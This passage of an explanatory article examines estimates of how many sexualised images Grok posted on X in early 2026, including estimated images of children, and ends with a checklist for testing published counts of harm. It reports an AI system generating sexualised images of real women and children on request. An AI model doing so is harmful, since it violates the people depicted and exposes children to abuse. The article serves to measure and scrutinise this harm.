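Repeating such an audit every year could show a trend, but the trend would also reflect removals. Shortly before Shultz published, prosecutors in New York seized eight of the websites, which ended the exposure of 19 members. A later audit would find fewer people even if abusers had moved to private chats and made more images.

### How many images Grok made

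Because Grok's replies were public, researchers had an unusual chance to count sexualised images without waiting for complaints. Conger and colleagues obtained data from an analytics company showing that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31, 2025 and January 8, 2026. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

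The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a period two days longer. It classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images. Chance explains very little of the difference between the estimates, because the margin of error for a random sample of this size is less than one percentage point. The higher figure includes men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. The French nonprofit AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of another sample of 20,000 images, and almost all of these people were women, according to AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026).

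Chance affects estimates more when the images are rarer. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, the margin of error means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These figures don't measure the number of victims, because some people may have asked Grok to alter their own pictures and others appeared many times. Conger and colleagues mention an older deepfake site that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio on X.

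Counting the people in the images would mean comparing their faces, which would create a database that could identify every victim. Audits that search by name carry the same danger. Politicians' names are public, but a school that searched for all its pupils would create a list of girls with links to the images. Researchers who do this kind of work should delete the links once they have checked them.

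The estimates also leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Private use continued after X restricted Grok's public image-making on January 8 and tightened the rules the following week, so a drop in public images would not show that people had stopped making them. Some plaintiffs sued months after the images appeared, so a rise in lawsuits would not show that people were making more.

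### Checks for a published count

A reader can test most published counts with a few questions:

1. **What does one unit represent?** It may be a person, an image, a report or a news story.
2. **Who has to act before a case is counted?** If it is the victim, ask what she risks by acting.
3. **Did the way of collecting cases change?** Look for a new form, law, advertising campaign or scanning program.
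4. **Have both periods had equal time to fill up?** Late reports make the most recent one look low.
5. **Do one or two entries account for most of the change?** If so, recalculate the trend without them.
6. **How much did use grow?** Without that figure, the count cannot show whether a system became safer.
7. **How large a change in reporting would reverse the conclusion?** The *AI Index* count of incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If the share of incidents that reached its sources also rose by 55%, say from 2% to 3.1%, there was no increase in harm at all.
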